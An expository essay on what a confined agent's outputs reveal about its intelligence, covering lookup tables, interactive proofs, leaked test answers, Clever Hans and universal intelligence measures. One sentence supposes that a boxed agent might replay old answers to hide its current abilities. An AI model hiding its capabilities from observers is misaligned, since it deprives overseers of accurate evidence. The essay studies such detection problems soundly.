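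Alexander concludes that no single deterministic environment can measure intelligence. If one could, every agent would be exactly as intelligent as some agent that ignores everything. He cites Sanghi and Dowe's observation that IQ tests are easy to automate because giving one takes little more than a list of questions with known answers. One way to avoid the problem with a single environment is to average over many.

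The lemma shows that B ignores its inputs, but not that B lacks intelligence. The simplest B is a recording of A. Another possible B contains a working copy of A and a simulation of the environment, and carries out whatever the copy decides. This B also ignores the outside world, but it does as much thinking as A. An observer therefore can't conclude that a system isn't thinking just because it ignores its surroundings.

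A recording also fails if the environment is partly random. If the task is to add two numbers that are drawn at random each time, the recorded answers won't match the new questions. A machine that relies on stored answers then needs one for every question that might come up.

### The inputs set the size of the table

Suppose the observer has *q* possible inputs on each turn, and the exchange lasts *k* turns. If a good reply may depend on everything the observer has sent so far, a lookup table needs up to

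*q + q² + … + qᵏ* entries.

The last term is the largest because it counts the full histories. If each reply takes *b* bits, the table's size in bits is *b* times its number of entries. Doubling the length of the replies only doubles the table's size, while doubling the number of turns roughly squares the number of entries.

| What the observer sends | What the system sends back | Storage a table needs |
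| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | A printout of any finite length | One recording |
| 20 yes-or-no questions, the same every time | One bit per question | 20 bits |
| One free choice of yes or no on each of 20 turns | One bit per turn | About 2 million bits |
| One question of ten words, from a vocabulary of 10,000 | One bit | Up to 10⁴⁰ bits |
| 40 chess moves, with about 30 options each time | 40 chess moves | Up to about 10⁵⁹ entries |

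The 20 stored bits would be enough even if the questions were twenty of the hardest problems in mathematics and had taken people centuries to answer. But if the machine had to answer any ten-word question drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there would be 10,000¹⁰, or 10⁴⁰, possible questions. A table that stored one yes-or-no answer per iron atom would then weigh nearly a trillion tonnes. The real requirement is smaller, because many of the questions are gibberish and could share one stock reply.

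A machine with no input, like the theorem-uttering agent, is the easiest to fake. A single recording is enough to reproduce any printout that an observer could finish reading, however deep the theorems are.

Chess is a narrow domain, but it still has far too many possible inputs for a lookup table. Storing a reply to each position instead of each history of moves would save a great deal of space, but there are still more than 10⁴⁰ positions. A set of twenty fixed questions could cover twenty different subjects, yet the table would need only twenty short answers.

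Low bandwidth makes intelligence easier to fake only if it restricts the questions. A patient who can signal only yes or no, but who hears whole sentences, can still receive a huge range of inputs. If the observer can also send only one bit at a time, a lookup table is feasible only for a short session. After 270 bits, or about 22 minutes at one bit every five seconds, there are about 2 × 10⁸¹ possible input histories, more than the usual estimate of 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. This assumes that the observer's choices are unpredictable and that the right reply depends on all of them.

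### Tables too large to exist

A table covering ordinary conversation would be much larger. Choi considers 100-word conversations over a 10,000-word vocabulary, of which there are 10⁴⁰⁰. If each stored response is also 100 words long, it takes about 1,300 bits, and the whole table takes about 10⁴⁰³ bits. Shortening every response to a single bit would still leave 10⁴⁰⁰ bits. With one entry per atom, the observable universe could hold a table only for questions of up to twenty words.

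Choi's count includes many meaningless strings, but even without them the table would be too large to build. Block, who anticipated this objection, supposes that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences, a figure he calls utterly arbitrary. An hour's conversation might contain 100 of them, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings. The tree version needs a branch only for each thing the judge might say, which reduces the number to about 10⁷⁵⁰ if the judge contributes half the sentences. Just six remarks from the judge allow 10⁹⁰ possible histories.

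Levesque's *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* uses an example in which the correct answers are indisputable. A person who can't add sits in a room with a book, receives a list of twenty ten-digit numbers, and has to return the total. The book, called Book A, gives the total for every possible list. A list contains 200 digits, so the book needs 10²⁰⁰ entries, although no answer has more than 12 digits. Levesque agrees that someone using Book A would only be looking up sums, but he points out that the book can't exist. A partial version wouldn't help either, because a book covering 10²⁰ lists would have a 1 in 10¹⁸⁰ chance of containing a randomly chosen list.

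Book B could exist, and it would be short enough to fit in a pamphlet. It has a small table of single-digit sums and instructions for working through the columns from the right, writing down the last digit of each column's total and carrying the rest. Levesque says someone who memorises Book B has really learned to add, even if she has never heard of addition.

Levesque says the same about a third book, which comes with a device that stores the sum of every pair of ten-digit numbers. That takes 10²⁰ entries, which he put at the limit of what engineers could build at the time. The reader still has to take the list apart and combine the results, so she is in effect doing arithmetic in base ten billion. But he concedes that if the task were only to add two ten-digit numbers, the device could answer in one step, and he would not say that its user knew how to add. Whether the outputs show real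 addition therefore depends on how large a problem the channel allows.

Levesque argues against John Searle's Chinese room, in which a man who knows no Chinese answers Chinese messages by following a rulebook. He argues that if no real book can fake long sums, it is hard to believe that one could fake open-ended conversation. This seems right about lookup tables, but it is less clear what it shows about intelligence, because a pocket calculator would also pass the test with twenty numbers. Ruling out a lookup table shows that the system does the processing the task requires, which for addition is entirely mechanical. Conversation may require much more, but Levesque admits that at present people can only speak vaguely about what a rulebook for Chinese would have to contain.

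Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, tries to reconcile most philosophers' view that passing the Turing test isn't sufficient for intelligence with the sense that it would seem merely stubborn to deny intelligence to a machine that passed a real, full-length test. In computer science, an interactive proof is an exchange in which a checker puts unpredictable questions to someone who claims to know something. A cheat may guess right once or twice, but the chance of getting through every round becomes negligible as the rounds increase. In a summary of the argument, Shieber (2006) says that the Turing test can show that a machine meets the extra conditions critics demand, if people accept a statistical proof instead of a logical one and make some weak assumptions about which machines could physically exist.

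Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that the makers of a memorising machine foresaw any given remark by the judge. If the chances are independent, the machine has only about a 0.5 per cent chance of answering fifty remarks in a row from storage. In an open conversation, the makers would soon do far worse than 90 per cent, because the number of possible conversation histories grows so quickly.

Adding storage hardly lengthens the test that a memorising machine could pass. Shieber (2014), in *Calculating the critical Turing Test length*, treats the maximum length as depending on the radius of the machine's storage and how densely it packs information, among other things. At a fixed density, a store with ten times the radius holds a thousand times as much, but one extra word from the judge, chosen freely from 10,000, multiplies the storage needed by ten thousand.

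Block has two replies to arguments from size, and the less convincing one is that programmers might make the table smaller. They could restrict the test to Basic English, which has 850 words, but that would only reduce Choi's 10⁴⁰⁰ to about 10²⁹³. Or they could design the machine to do no better than an ordinary person, who misreads questions, gets bored and rambles. A modest tree might then be enough if the programmers added conversational tricks like those of ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words. Block accepts that such savings only postpone the combinatorial explosion, though he thinks they might do so for long enough.

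Block's main reply is that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is. If intelligence were simply the capacity to reply sensibly, an unintelligent machine with that capacity would be a contradiction, like a married bachelor. But Block's description of such a machine seems consistent, however many atoms it would need. Some defenders of the behavioural view amend it to say that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly without an explosive growth in the resources needed. Block answers that this concedes his point, because the amended definition depends on how the system works inside.

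Block also describes a machine to which the size argument may not apply. It computes the movements of every particle in a person's body and types whatever that person would have typed. It needs no stored conversations, and the same apparatus could keep going for years. Block thinks this machine isn't intelligent, but he calls that only arguable and doesn't claim to have made the full case. Many people would say that such a detailed simulation thinks. If Block is right, ruling out a lookup table doesn't rule out every unintelligent machine.

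Block is mainly discussing what intelligence is and Shieber how to detect it, so both can be right. Block's machine shows that intelligence isn't just the capacity to reply sensibly, but it gives a judge little practical reason to doubt what she learns from an hour of free conversation, because no real machine could store all the replies it would need. Shieber's argument, however, works only if the channel allows many possible inputs. If the observer can ask only twenty questions, and the maker has already seen them, a lookup table is practical and probably the easiest way to pass.

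### Intelligence density

Choi tries to build the difference between storing answers and working them out into a measure. He defines the intelligence density of a system S as

*I(S) = log₂ N(S) / C(S)*.

N is the number of independent outputs the system can give in response to different inputs. Two outputs are independent if knowing one doesn't make the other shorter to describe. C is the length in bits of a full description of the system, including its program and stored data but not its working memory. A high density means the system can do many different things for its size.

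His main example is multiplication. A table of the products of single digits has 100 entries of about 7 bits each, so C is about 700. The school method uses this table plus perhaps 100 bits of rules for splitting numbers into digits and carrying, so C is about 800. There are about 10²ⁿ pairs of *n*-digit numbers, and the logarithm of that is about 6.6*n*, so the school method has a density of about 6.6*n*/800.

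| System | C in bits | N | Density |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Table of one-digit products | 700 | 100 | 0.009 |
| Table of products up to 99 × 99 | 70,000 | 10,000 | 0.0002 |
| School method, one digit | 800 | 100 | 0.008 |
| School method, two digits | 800 | 10,000 | 0.017 |
| School method, 100 digits | 800 | 10²⁰⁰ | 0.83 |

Choi gives a density of 0.00005 for the larger table, but his formula gives about 0.0002. The true figure is nearer 0.0001, because a product such as 9,801 doesn't fit in 7 bits. The pattern is the same with any of these figures. The small table has a slightly higher density than the school method on single digits, but the method's density is far higher at two digits and keeps rising as digits are added, because its description never gets longer.

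In these terms, Choi's criterion for knowing a domain is that N grows without limit while C stays fixed. The school method of addition meets this criterion, but no lookup table does. An electronic circuit that adds numbers of a fixed width also fails, although it stores no sums, because wider numbers need more components and so its density levels off. Choi says such circuits compute sums without knowing addition, even though, for every number it can take, a circuit may give the same answers as a program that does know addition.

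A fixed, finite domain can never meet this criterion. If the channel allows only M different inputs, the system has at most M outputs to count, so its density can't exceed (log₂ M)/C and can't grow without limit. This applies to humans as well as lookup tables. A locked-in patient who answers the same twenty yes-or-no questions can't show that she knows anything in Choi's sense, however much she understands.

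The natural response, treating the twenty questions as a sample from a larger domain such as arithmetic, assumes that the patient could also answer longer questions that the channel doesn't carry. Twenty fixed answers are poor evidence for that. Choi allows that an interrogator doesn't need an infinite test in practice, since one problem beyond anything the system could have stored may be enough to reveal a lookup table. The interrogator can use this test only if the channel can carry the problem.

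An observer also needs more than behaviour to apply the criterion. The larger table and the school method give the same 10,000 products, so she can't tell from those products which system has the longer description. But she may not need the exact length. If she knows that a device holds at most a trillion bits, and it correctly multiplies 100-digit numbers that she has chosen at random, she can be confident that it isn't reading the answers from a complete table, because the table would need 10²⁰⁰ entries. She doesn't learn the device's capacity from its outputs, though. Shieber also relies on a storage limit, but a much weaker one, which is that no machine can store more than physics allows.

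Choi isn't consistent about what N counts. For a simple logic gate, he counts the two possible outputs, 0 and 1, although there are four possible inputs. For multiplication, he counts pairs of inputs, although some pairs, such as 2 × 6 and 3 × 4, give the same output, and the one-digit table contains only 37 different products. The difference matters for systems with narrow outputs. Consider a program that correctly answers yes or no when asked whether a number of any length is prime. If N counts outputs, N is always 2, and the program doesn't qualify as knowing which numbers are prime. If N counts inputs, the program does qualify, but so does a machine that always answers yes. Choi could perhaps distinguish the program from the machine by counting independent runs of answers instead of single answers.

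### Whose intelligence does a recording show?

Block argues that any wit in his machine's replies belongs to the programmers. If it makes a clever pun, one of them thought of that pun as a reply to that same conversation. He compares the machine to a two-way radio, which also gives sensible replies without being intelligent. Unlike a person replying by radio, who has to hear the question first, the programmers finished writing the stored conversations before the judge typed anything.

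Block says that if engineers build a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems, the intelligence it shows is its own and not theirs, just as a child's intelligence is not its parents'. Choi similarly thinks that somebody's understanding produced the Chinese room's rulebook, but that a good enough rulebook can then answer questions its author never considered. A useful check is whether anyone had settled the answer before the machine gave it. Some systems would give a mixed result, such as a chess program that plays its first ten moves from a stored list of expert openings and works out the rest. An observer couldn't tell from the moves alone where it switched.

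A recording doesn't always have an intelligent author. Block notes that his machine could in theory arise by cosmic accident, and then its replies wouldn't reflect anyone's intelligence. An observer can safely ignore that possibility when the conversation is long and varied. More realistically, the author may have used a mechanical method. A recording of the output of a program that finds theorems by brute force would be no better evidence of intelligence than the original output.

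A system that replays answers may still be intelligent. Block imagines someone with a phenomenal memory who recites replies prepared by a team of philosophers. The replies reflect the philosophers' brilliance, but the reciter still has some thought and reason of his own, since he wants to impress people and believes that reciting the replies will impress them. A boxed agent might replay old answers because it is bored, or to hide what it can do now.

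Suppose, finally, that the engineer recorded a year of theorems from one of her twin machines, then took the machine away and left the recording playing in the sealed room. If the theorems were too hard to find by brute force, someone reading the printout might rightly infer that an intelligent system had once produced them, but would be wrong to infer that the system was still in the room. Asking a question the engineer could not have foreseen would show whether anything in the room could still work out an answer, but the room has no way to receive questions.

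## How much can a few answers tell an observer?

Suppose the engineer gives the sealed room a microphone and a lamp. An observer can ask whatever she likes, and the machine can flash green for yes or red for no. She asks twenty questions, and the machine answers them all correctly. Her conclusion should depend on what else could have produced those flashes.

### Twenty correct answers

A machine that flashes at random has an even chance of getting each question right, so its chance of getting all twenty right is 1 in 2²⁰, or 1 in 1,048,576. A machine that knows enough to be right 90 per cent of the time gets all twenty right with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12. A perfect record is therefore about 127,000 times more probable if the machine knows than if it guesses, a figure called the likelihood ratio.

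The observer multiplies this ratio by her starting odds that the machine knows the answers. Suppose those odds were 1 to 1,000, meaning she thought it a thousand times more likely that the machine was guessing. After twenty right answers, the odds are about 127 to 1 that it knows, a probability of just over 99 per cent.

Each right answer multiplies the odds by 1.8, and each wrong one divides them by 5. With one mistake in twenty, the observer would end at about 14 to 1. With five mistakes, the likelihood ratio would be only about 2, because 15 out of 20 is an unlikely score for either machine. The calculation also assumes that the questions are independent. If a machine has correctly answered that Paris is in France, a correct answer that Paris is in Europe adds little evidence.

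So far, the only alternative to real knowledge has been guessing. Suppose the observer adds a third possibility, that the machine already has the answers to her questions, and considers it as likely as real knowledge.

| Kind of machine | Weight beforehand | Chance of 20 right | Share afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Guesses | 1,000 | about 1 in a million | 0.1% |
| Is right 90 per cent of the time | 1 | 0.12 | 11% |
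| Has the answers already | 1 | 1 | 89% |

The twenty correct answers all but rule out guessing, but they slightly favour a leaked list over knowledge, because a machine that works out its answers sometimes makes mistakes. If the machine also answered another twenty questions from the same list correctly, the perfect score on forty would favour the leak by about 68 to 1.

Questions that aren't on the leaked list do help, because a machine that relies on the list has to guess the answers. Ten right answers to such questions multiply the odds against a leak by about 357, whereas even ten thousand right answers to questions on the list are no evidence against it. Asking for longer answers helps only to rule out guessing. One question with a five-digit answer gives almost as much evidence against guessing as the twenty yes-or-no questions, but none against the machine having seen the answer.

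The observer also wants to know how the system would answer questions she hasn't asked. Shieber compares this to throwing darts at random at a black board with one red region. If 75 of 100 darts land in the red, the region probably covers more than half the board. He says that a system has a general capacity if it would respond correctly to more than half of all possible inputs, and he tests it on *k* inputs drawn at random. The chance that a system without the capacity gets more than three-quarters of them right is less than *e*^(−*k*/16). That is about 1 in 500 for 100 inputs and 1 in 10²⁷ for 1,000. For 300 inputs he gives 1 in 10¹⁰, but his formula gives about 1 in 140 million. The error doesn't affect his argument, because the formula greatly overstates the chance. For example, a system that is right half the time would score 75 or more out of 100 only about once in 3.5 million tries.

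Shieber is discussing sensible conversation, which nobody produces half the time by luck. Random guessing gets about half of yes-or-no questions right, so the threshold for those would have to be well above half.

### A test that allows only yes and no

In 1997, Chris McKinstry proposed the Minimum Intelligent Signal Test (MIST), which works much like the lamp. He objected that the Turing test has only two results, pass or fail, which is of little use to someone trying to build an intelligent system step by step. He also wanted to stop machines from dodging questions, as chat programs often did in competitions.

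Łupkowski and Jurowska (2019), in *The Minimum Intelligent Signal Test as an Alternative to the Turing Test*, describe the procedure:

1. The testers collect yes-or-no questions that people can answer, about half of them with the answer yes, so that a machine gains nothing by always giving the same reply.
2. They put the questions to the machine in random order, and shuffle them again for each new trial.
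3. A judge, or a program that compares the replies with people's answers, marks each reply as consistent or inconsistent with human intelligence.
4. The score is the percentage of consistent replies, which should be above the 50 per cent that guessing would produce.

McKinstry gathered about 80,000 items, many from the public through a website that ran from 2000 to 2005. They include "Is Madonna a woman?", "Is pregnancy contagious?" and "Is a cell something that can contain either a nucleus or a prisoner?"

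He expected such questions to be easy for people and hard for machines. He modelled them partly on those of the cognitive scientist Robert French, who had suggested asking how good a name "Flugly" would be for a film star or a teddy bear. French thought that only something that had lived a human life would answer as people do. But in 2001 Peter Turney published results from a simple program that used a search engine to measure how closely words were associated on the web. On a scale of 1 to 10, it rated "Flugly" 1 as a name for a glamorous actress and 10 as a name for a teddy bear. The program had no human experience, but it could draw on a great deal of text by people who did. A right answer to such a question shows that a system has access to what people know or feel, but not that it can reason about it.

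Łupkowski and Jurowska also tested McKinstry's hope that marking would be easy. They asked 137 people to answer fifty of the questions, and showed another 126 people the same questions with the stored answers, telling them that a computer program had replied. They measured agreement with a statistic called kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance agreement. Kappa was 0.79 for the people answering and only 0.05 for the judges. Judges became suspicious of the simplest items. For example, one judge who was told that Napoleon was dead replied that a roommate's cat was called Napoleon and was doing well.

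The gap probably exaggerates the problem. The judges used a five-point scale while the others chose between yes and no, and kappa can be very low when most ratings fall at one end of a scale. A program that compares replies with a stored key also avoids the difficulty, as the two authors partly accept. But somebody still has to write the key, and the score measures agreement with ordinary people of a particular time and place. One question was about SETI, the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, which several judges had never heard of.

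Leaked answers would be more damaging. All 80,000 would fit in ten kilobytes, and a machine that stored them would score 100 per cent. The tester could respond by changing the questions. If the list includes "Is the sun bigger than my foot?", she could ask instead whether the sun is bigger than her liver, or whether the star Alpha Centauri A is bigger than her foot. The list wouldn't contain these answers, so the machine would have to know how big things are.

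Mitropolsky (2026), in *What is Intelligence?*, similarly complains that tests for AI models lose value once their questions and solutions enter the training data. He proposes letting the systems question each other. System A ranks at least as high as system B if B, questioning an unseen partner, can do little better than chance at telling another copy of B from A pretending to be B. He thinks publicity would improve this test because systems would learn to ask harder questions. But the result depends on B being a competent questioner, which his argument partly assumes, and on the two sides being able to exchange enough information. If the exchange were limited to whether sums were correct, a mathematician might be unable to tell a pocket calculator from another mathematician.

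### Hard to find, easy to check

McKinstry's testers can mark the answers because they already know them. An observer can also test a system that knows more than she does, if she picks questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check.

In 1903 the mathematician Frank Nelson Cole showed that 147,573,952,589,676,412,927 equals 193,707,721 times 761,838,257,287. He reportedly spent three years of Sundays finding the factors. Anyone who can do long multiplication can check them in well under an hour.

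The observer can use the same imbalance to test the machine in the room. She draws 600-digit numbers at random until she finds one that is not prime but that her own computer can't factor. She can use quick tests to show that a number is not prime without finding its factors. She then asks the machine for a factor, one binary digit at a time, with green for 1 and red for 0. The smallest factor has at most 300 decimal digits, which is about 1,000 flashes, or less than an hour and a half at one every five seconds. She can't check any single flash, but once she has them all, she can check the factor with one division.

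A machine that factored the number could hardly have guessed the answer or had it stored. The observer couldn't have given the answer away by accident, because she didn't know it. But the machine may have found a fast way to factor numbers on an ordinary computer, since nobody has proved that there isn't one, or it may be a large quantum computer running a method that Peter Shor published in 1994. Such a computer might do nothing else of interest.

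### A weak questioner and a strong answerer

Some claims have no short piece of evidence that an observer could check in one go. Take two large networks of dots joined by lines, which may or may not be the same network drawn in two ways. If they are the same, the machine can show it by saying which dot in one matches which dot in the other. If they are different, nobody knows a similarly short written proof that works for every pair. An interactive proof can fill the gap. Shieber adapts an example from Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson:

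1. The observer secretly tosses a coin to choose one of the two networks.
2. She redraws it with the dots shuffled and unlabelled, and sends the drawing to the machine.
3. The machine says which network she started from.
4. She compares its answer with her coin.

If the networks differ, a capable machine is right every time. If they are the same, the drawing fits both, and no machine, however intelligent, can tell how the coin landed. The machine is then right only half the time, and its chance of passing twenty rounds is again 1 in 1,048,576. A stored list doesn't help, because it can't contain coin tosses she hasn't made yet. The example matters more for its method than for its difficulty, since existing programs can compare most pairs of networks quickly.

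In 1990 Adi Shamir showed how far this method reaches by proving that two classes of yes-or-no problems, IP and PSPACE, are the same. IP contains the problems for which a questioner with limited computing time and some coin tosses can check a "yes", however powerful and dishonest the answerer is. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve in a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is whether the first player can force a win from a given position in the board game Hex, on a board of any size. Trying every line of play takes little memory but could take longer than the age of the universe.

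The main idea, which came from work by Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan, is easiest to see with a sum. Suppose the machine claims that a certain polynomial in 100 variables, added up over every way of setting each variable to 0 or 1, comes to T. There are about 10³⁰ settings, far too many for the observer to add up. Instead, they do this:

1. She asks for the sum with the first variable left open. The machine's reply should be a short formula in that one variable.
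2. She checks that the formula's values at 0 and at 1 add up to T.
3. She picks a random number, puts it in place of the first variable, and asks the machine to justify the formula's value there.
4. They do the same for the second variable, then the third, until every variable has a number. She then works out the original polynomial once, for those numbers, and compares.

If T is wrong, the machine has to start by sending a false formula, because the true one wouldn't add up to T. Two different polynomials of low degree agree at only a few points, so the false formula and the true one almost certainly give different values at her random number. The machine then has to defend a new false claim, and this repeats until she can check the claim herself. Shamir extended this method to statements such as "whatever my opponent does, I have a winning reply", so it also covers games.

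An observer can therefore verify a boxed agent's answers without trusting it, even if she could never have worked them out herself, provided that the problem is in PSPACE and she can send challenges that the agent can't predict. Alexander's theorem-printing machine meets neither condition. It has no input, and its claims about codes for ordinals lie far outside PSPACE, since no mechanical method can settle them all. The theorem also puts no limit on how much computation the answerer may need, so a highly intelligent machine might fail only because the computation would take it a billion years.

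Such exchanges can establish abilities as well as facts. Shieber cites Mihir Bellare and Goldreich, who showed that, roughly, if a machine can succeed as the answerer in a proof about computing some function, it can compute that function. But the proof doesn't show that the machine can compute any other function, so a machine that can analyse any Hex position may be unable to follow a story. Random sampling likewise supports conclusions only about the range of questions the observer sampled. To learn how general the machine's abilities are, she has to sample from a wide range, which a channel limited to one domain doesn't allow.

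The exchange also convinces only the person who ran it. A record of twenty correctly called coin tosses proves nothing to an outsider, because the observer could have written it without the system. Shieber sees the same weakness in published conversations with machines. If the questioner keeps to topics she knows the program handles well, the result is a "cooked demo", which impresses readers but is no evidence of the program's general ability.

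A successful exchange also does not show where the ability is. In 1987 Yvo Desmedt and two colleagues described a fraud against systems that use interactive proofs to check identity. The impostor passes each challenge on to the real person, who thinks it is an ordinary check, and passes the replies back. Block's chess player who copies one grandmaster's moves against another uses the same trick. In both cases the answers to new questions are good, but somebody else produces them.

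### Clever Hans

This can happen without any intention to cheat. In 1904 a horse called Hans drew crowds in Berlin. His owner, Wilhelm von Osten, had trained him to answer questions by tapping a hoof, and Hans appeared to read, add and tell the date. According to FutureLearn, a commission concluded there was no trickery and handed the case to a young psychologist, Oskar Pfungst.

Pfungst's *Clever Hans* reports trials in which the questioner knew the answer and others in which he didn't. To test addition, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so only Hans could know the total.

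| Task | Right when the questioner knew | Right when he did not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reading a numeral | 98% of 42 | 8% of 49 |
| Finding a named word on a row of cards | 14 of 14 | 0 of 12 |
| Adding two whispered numbers | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |
| Counting balls | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

The scores in the middle column are strong evidence against luck, but they don't show whether Hans could add or was getting the answers from the questioner. The last column separates these two explanations. A horse that could add and was right 90 per cent of the time would score 3 or fewer out of 31 only about three times in 10²⁵.

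Pfungst then tested whether Hans needed to see the questioner. With large blinders on, Hans was right in 89 per cent of 56 trials when he could see the questioner and in 6 per cent of 35 when he could not. An earlier set of blinders was too small, and in 39 of 108 trials nobody could be sure whether he had looked round them. He was right in 72 per cent of those 39. Anyone who counted them as trials without sight, as von Osten did, would have concluded that Hans didn't need to see anyone.

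The cue was a movement of the questioner's head. After setting a problem, the questioner leaned forward slightly to watch the hoof, and Hans began to tap. At the right number the questioner's head jerked up very slightly, and Hans stopped. Most questioners didn't know they were making these movements. Pfungst confirmed the cue by moving on purpose. When he asked for 13 but stayed bent until he had counted 20, Hans tapped 20.

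Tapping is easy to steer because Hans only had to stop at the right moment. A single twitch could therefore give him the answer to a question of any difficulty. New questions would not have exposed him, because he could "solve" any sum that the questioner had just worked out. An observer can rule out a stored list of answers by asking new questions, but can rule out a helper only by asking questions that the helper can't answer.

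Hans could notice movements so slight that people watching closely for them saw nothing. His admirers, who were testing him for arithmetic, missed this ability.

### Facilitated communication

In facilitated communication, a helper supports the hand or arm of a disabled person who points to letters on a keyboard. The method spread in the early 1990s, when people with autism or severe intellectual disabilities, many of whom spoke little or not at all, began to produce fluent sentences. Many parents and teachers concluded that a problem with movement had hidden normal or even superior intelligence, as paralysis can.

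Douglas Wheeler and three colleagues published one of the first controlled trials of facilitated communication (FC) in 1993, at a centre in New York State. *Do Critics of FC "Presume Lack of Competence"?*, a post on a website critical of the method, says that the nine helpers firmly believed in it and that the researchers expected the trial to support it. The researchers used a screen so that they could show the helper and the disabled person either the same picture or different ones. The pairs typed the name of the disabled person's picture only when the helper had seen the same one. When the pictures differed, any picture they named correctly was the helper's.

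In *Authorship in Facilitated Communication*, Saloviita, Leppänen and Ojalammi (2014) tested all eleven pupils who used facilitated communication in two schools in a Finnish city. When the helper knew the answer, 81 out of 100 replies were correct, but when the helper did not, only 3 out of 190 were even partly correct. One of those three was "pocketknife", which the same pupil had just typed as the answer for a ball.

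Supporters of the method had objected that formal tests make people anxious and that some disabled people have trouble finding an exact word. The researchers therefore used the school's own speech therapist, used no screens and accepted approximate answers. In any case, neither problem explains which wrong answers appeared. In one task, the pupil saw a picture of a rabbit asleep in a cage, while the helper saw only the word "sleeps". Four of the typed answers were about a sleeping girl or a girl asleep in bed or at home, or just said "sleeps", and none mentioned a rabbit. A nervous pupil might well type nothing or the wrong word, but would be very unlikely to type a word that only the helper had seen. Showing the two people different things is therefore a better test than blindfolding the helper, which can only show that the answers stop.

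In another task, the helpers kept their eyes closed while the researcher turned the keyboard face down. Two pupils turned it back over. The others kept tapping the blank side, with the helpers guiding their hands.

The trials showed who was writing, but not how much the pupils understood. The helpers' involvement even hid some of what the pupils could do. One pupil could write his name with a pen, but typed "gåujy" when a helper with closed eyes held his hand. Another, working alone, typed that a teddy bear was eating honey, but she typed nonsense when she had help. The helpers seem to have been sincere. Researchers attributed their influence to small, unconscious movements, much like von Osten's.

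Some researchers still defend the method or its successors. *Individuals with developmental disabilities make their own stylistic contributions to text* finds traces of both people's style in facilitated writing, which is evidence against the view that the helper does everything, but acknowledges that style can't show whose thoughts the text expresses. The Transmitter describes a dispute over a 2020 eye-tracking study of people who spell on letter boards. The study's author, Vikram Jaswal, says the participants "were spelling their own thoughts". Hemsley and Bryant (2018), in *Systematic Review of Facilitated Communication 2014–2018 Finds No New Evidence*, found no study showing that the disabled person was the author. Schlosser, in *Systematic Review of Authorship in Rapid Prompting Method, Spelling to Communicate*, looked for controlled trials of authorship in the newer methods and found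 none, so no such trial has shown whether they work.

A few correct answers would be convincing. Suppose that, for each question, a researcher draws a picture at random from a set of 1,000 and shows it only to the person who is spelling, while a helper assists as usual. The chance of guessing three names correctly in a row would be about one in a billion.

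## What do general measures of intelligence say about a confined agent?

The trials of Clever Hans and facilitated communication showed who was answering, but only for the kinds of question the testers asked. Some researchers have tried to define intelligence across every kind of task. In the best-known attempt, *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) reduced psychologists' definitions to one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They then expressed it as a formula.

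### Scoring an agent across all environments

In their model, the agent and its environment take turns, and each observation comes with a reward from 0 to 1. The reward takes the place of instructions, because a dog or a simple program can't understand instructions but can learn what earns a treat. The agent's score is

*Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)*, summed over every environment μ in the set E.

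- **π** (pi) is the agent's policy.
- **μ** (mu) is one environment. **E** contains every environment that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never total more than 1. An environment may involve chance, as long as a program can work out the odds.
- **V(π, μ)** is the total reward that the agent can expect to earn in that environment.
- **K(μ)** is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity in bits.
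- **2^(−K(μ))** is the environment's weight. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- **Υ** (upsilon) is the total, which Legg and Hutter call the agent's universal intelligence.

There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have equal weight. Legg and Hutter give simple ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the data. IQ tests rely on it too. People continue 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula also fits the four numbers and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts judging performance over many environments but rejects this use of Occam's razor.

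Suppose there are only three environments, with programs of 3, 4 and 10 bits (real programs would be longer), and the agent has two buttons. In the first environment, one button always gives a reward. In the second, the agent gets a reward whenever it presses a different button from last time. The third is chess, with moves encoded as button presses.

| Agent | One good button (weight 1/8) | Alternating (weight 1/16) | Chess (weight 1/1,024) | Score |
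| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Presses at random | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.094 |
| Plays perfect chess, otherwise presses at random | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.095 |
| Learns simple patterns, hopeless at chess | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.169 |

Playing chess perfectly adds less than 0.001 to the score. Legg and Hutter similarly give Deep Blue a very low score, below that of a simple program that only keeps a table of which actions have earned rewards. AIXI, an imaginary agent that no computer could run, scores highest. It considers every environment consistent with what it has seen, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and picks the action with the highest expected reward.

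### Two ways to confine an agent

If the engineer shuts one of her twin machines in a room where nothing it does earns a reward, that machine's score stays the same, because the formula adds up what the agent would earn in all environments and the room is only one of them. On this reading, confinement does not affect intelligence. Block's account in terms of capacities implies the same.

The score doesn't change over the following year, because a policy already specifies what the agent would do after any possible history, and the formula starts every environment from the beginning. Learning Portuguese therefore adds nothing to the free twin's score, which already included its ability to learn the language. To compare what the twins can do now, the engineer would have to score each one as a new agent with its past year built in. Their scores could then differ.

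The engineer also has to decide where the agent ends. If she has cut the cable to the printer, the twin's policy is unchanged when she counts the cable as part of the room, but when she counts it as part of the twin, the policy is now to send nothing whatever happens. She can apply the formula equally well to either policy.

The second reading restricts the signals themselves. To compute a score, one must first list the symbols the agent can send and receive. A different list gives a different set of environments, and therefore a different measure. If only one button is good, an agent that presses at random finds it half the time when there are two buttons, but only 1% of the time when there are a hundred. So a score of 0.2 on two different interfaces need not mean the same thing.

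A narrow interface doesn't have to exclude any tasks. If signals pass both ways, an environment can encode letters as groups of button presses. The code makes the environment's program a little longer, which slightly lowers its weight in the measure, and the agent has to work out the code before it can earn any reward. The ranking of two agents might reverse when they can use only buttons instead of letters, because one of them is slow to learn codes.

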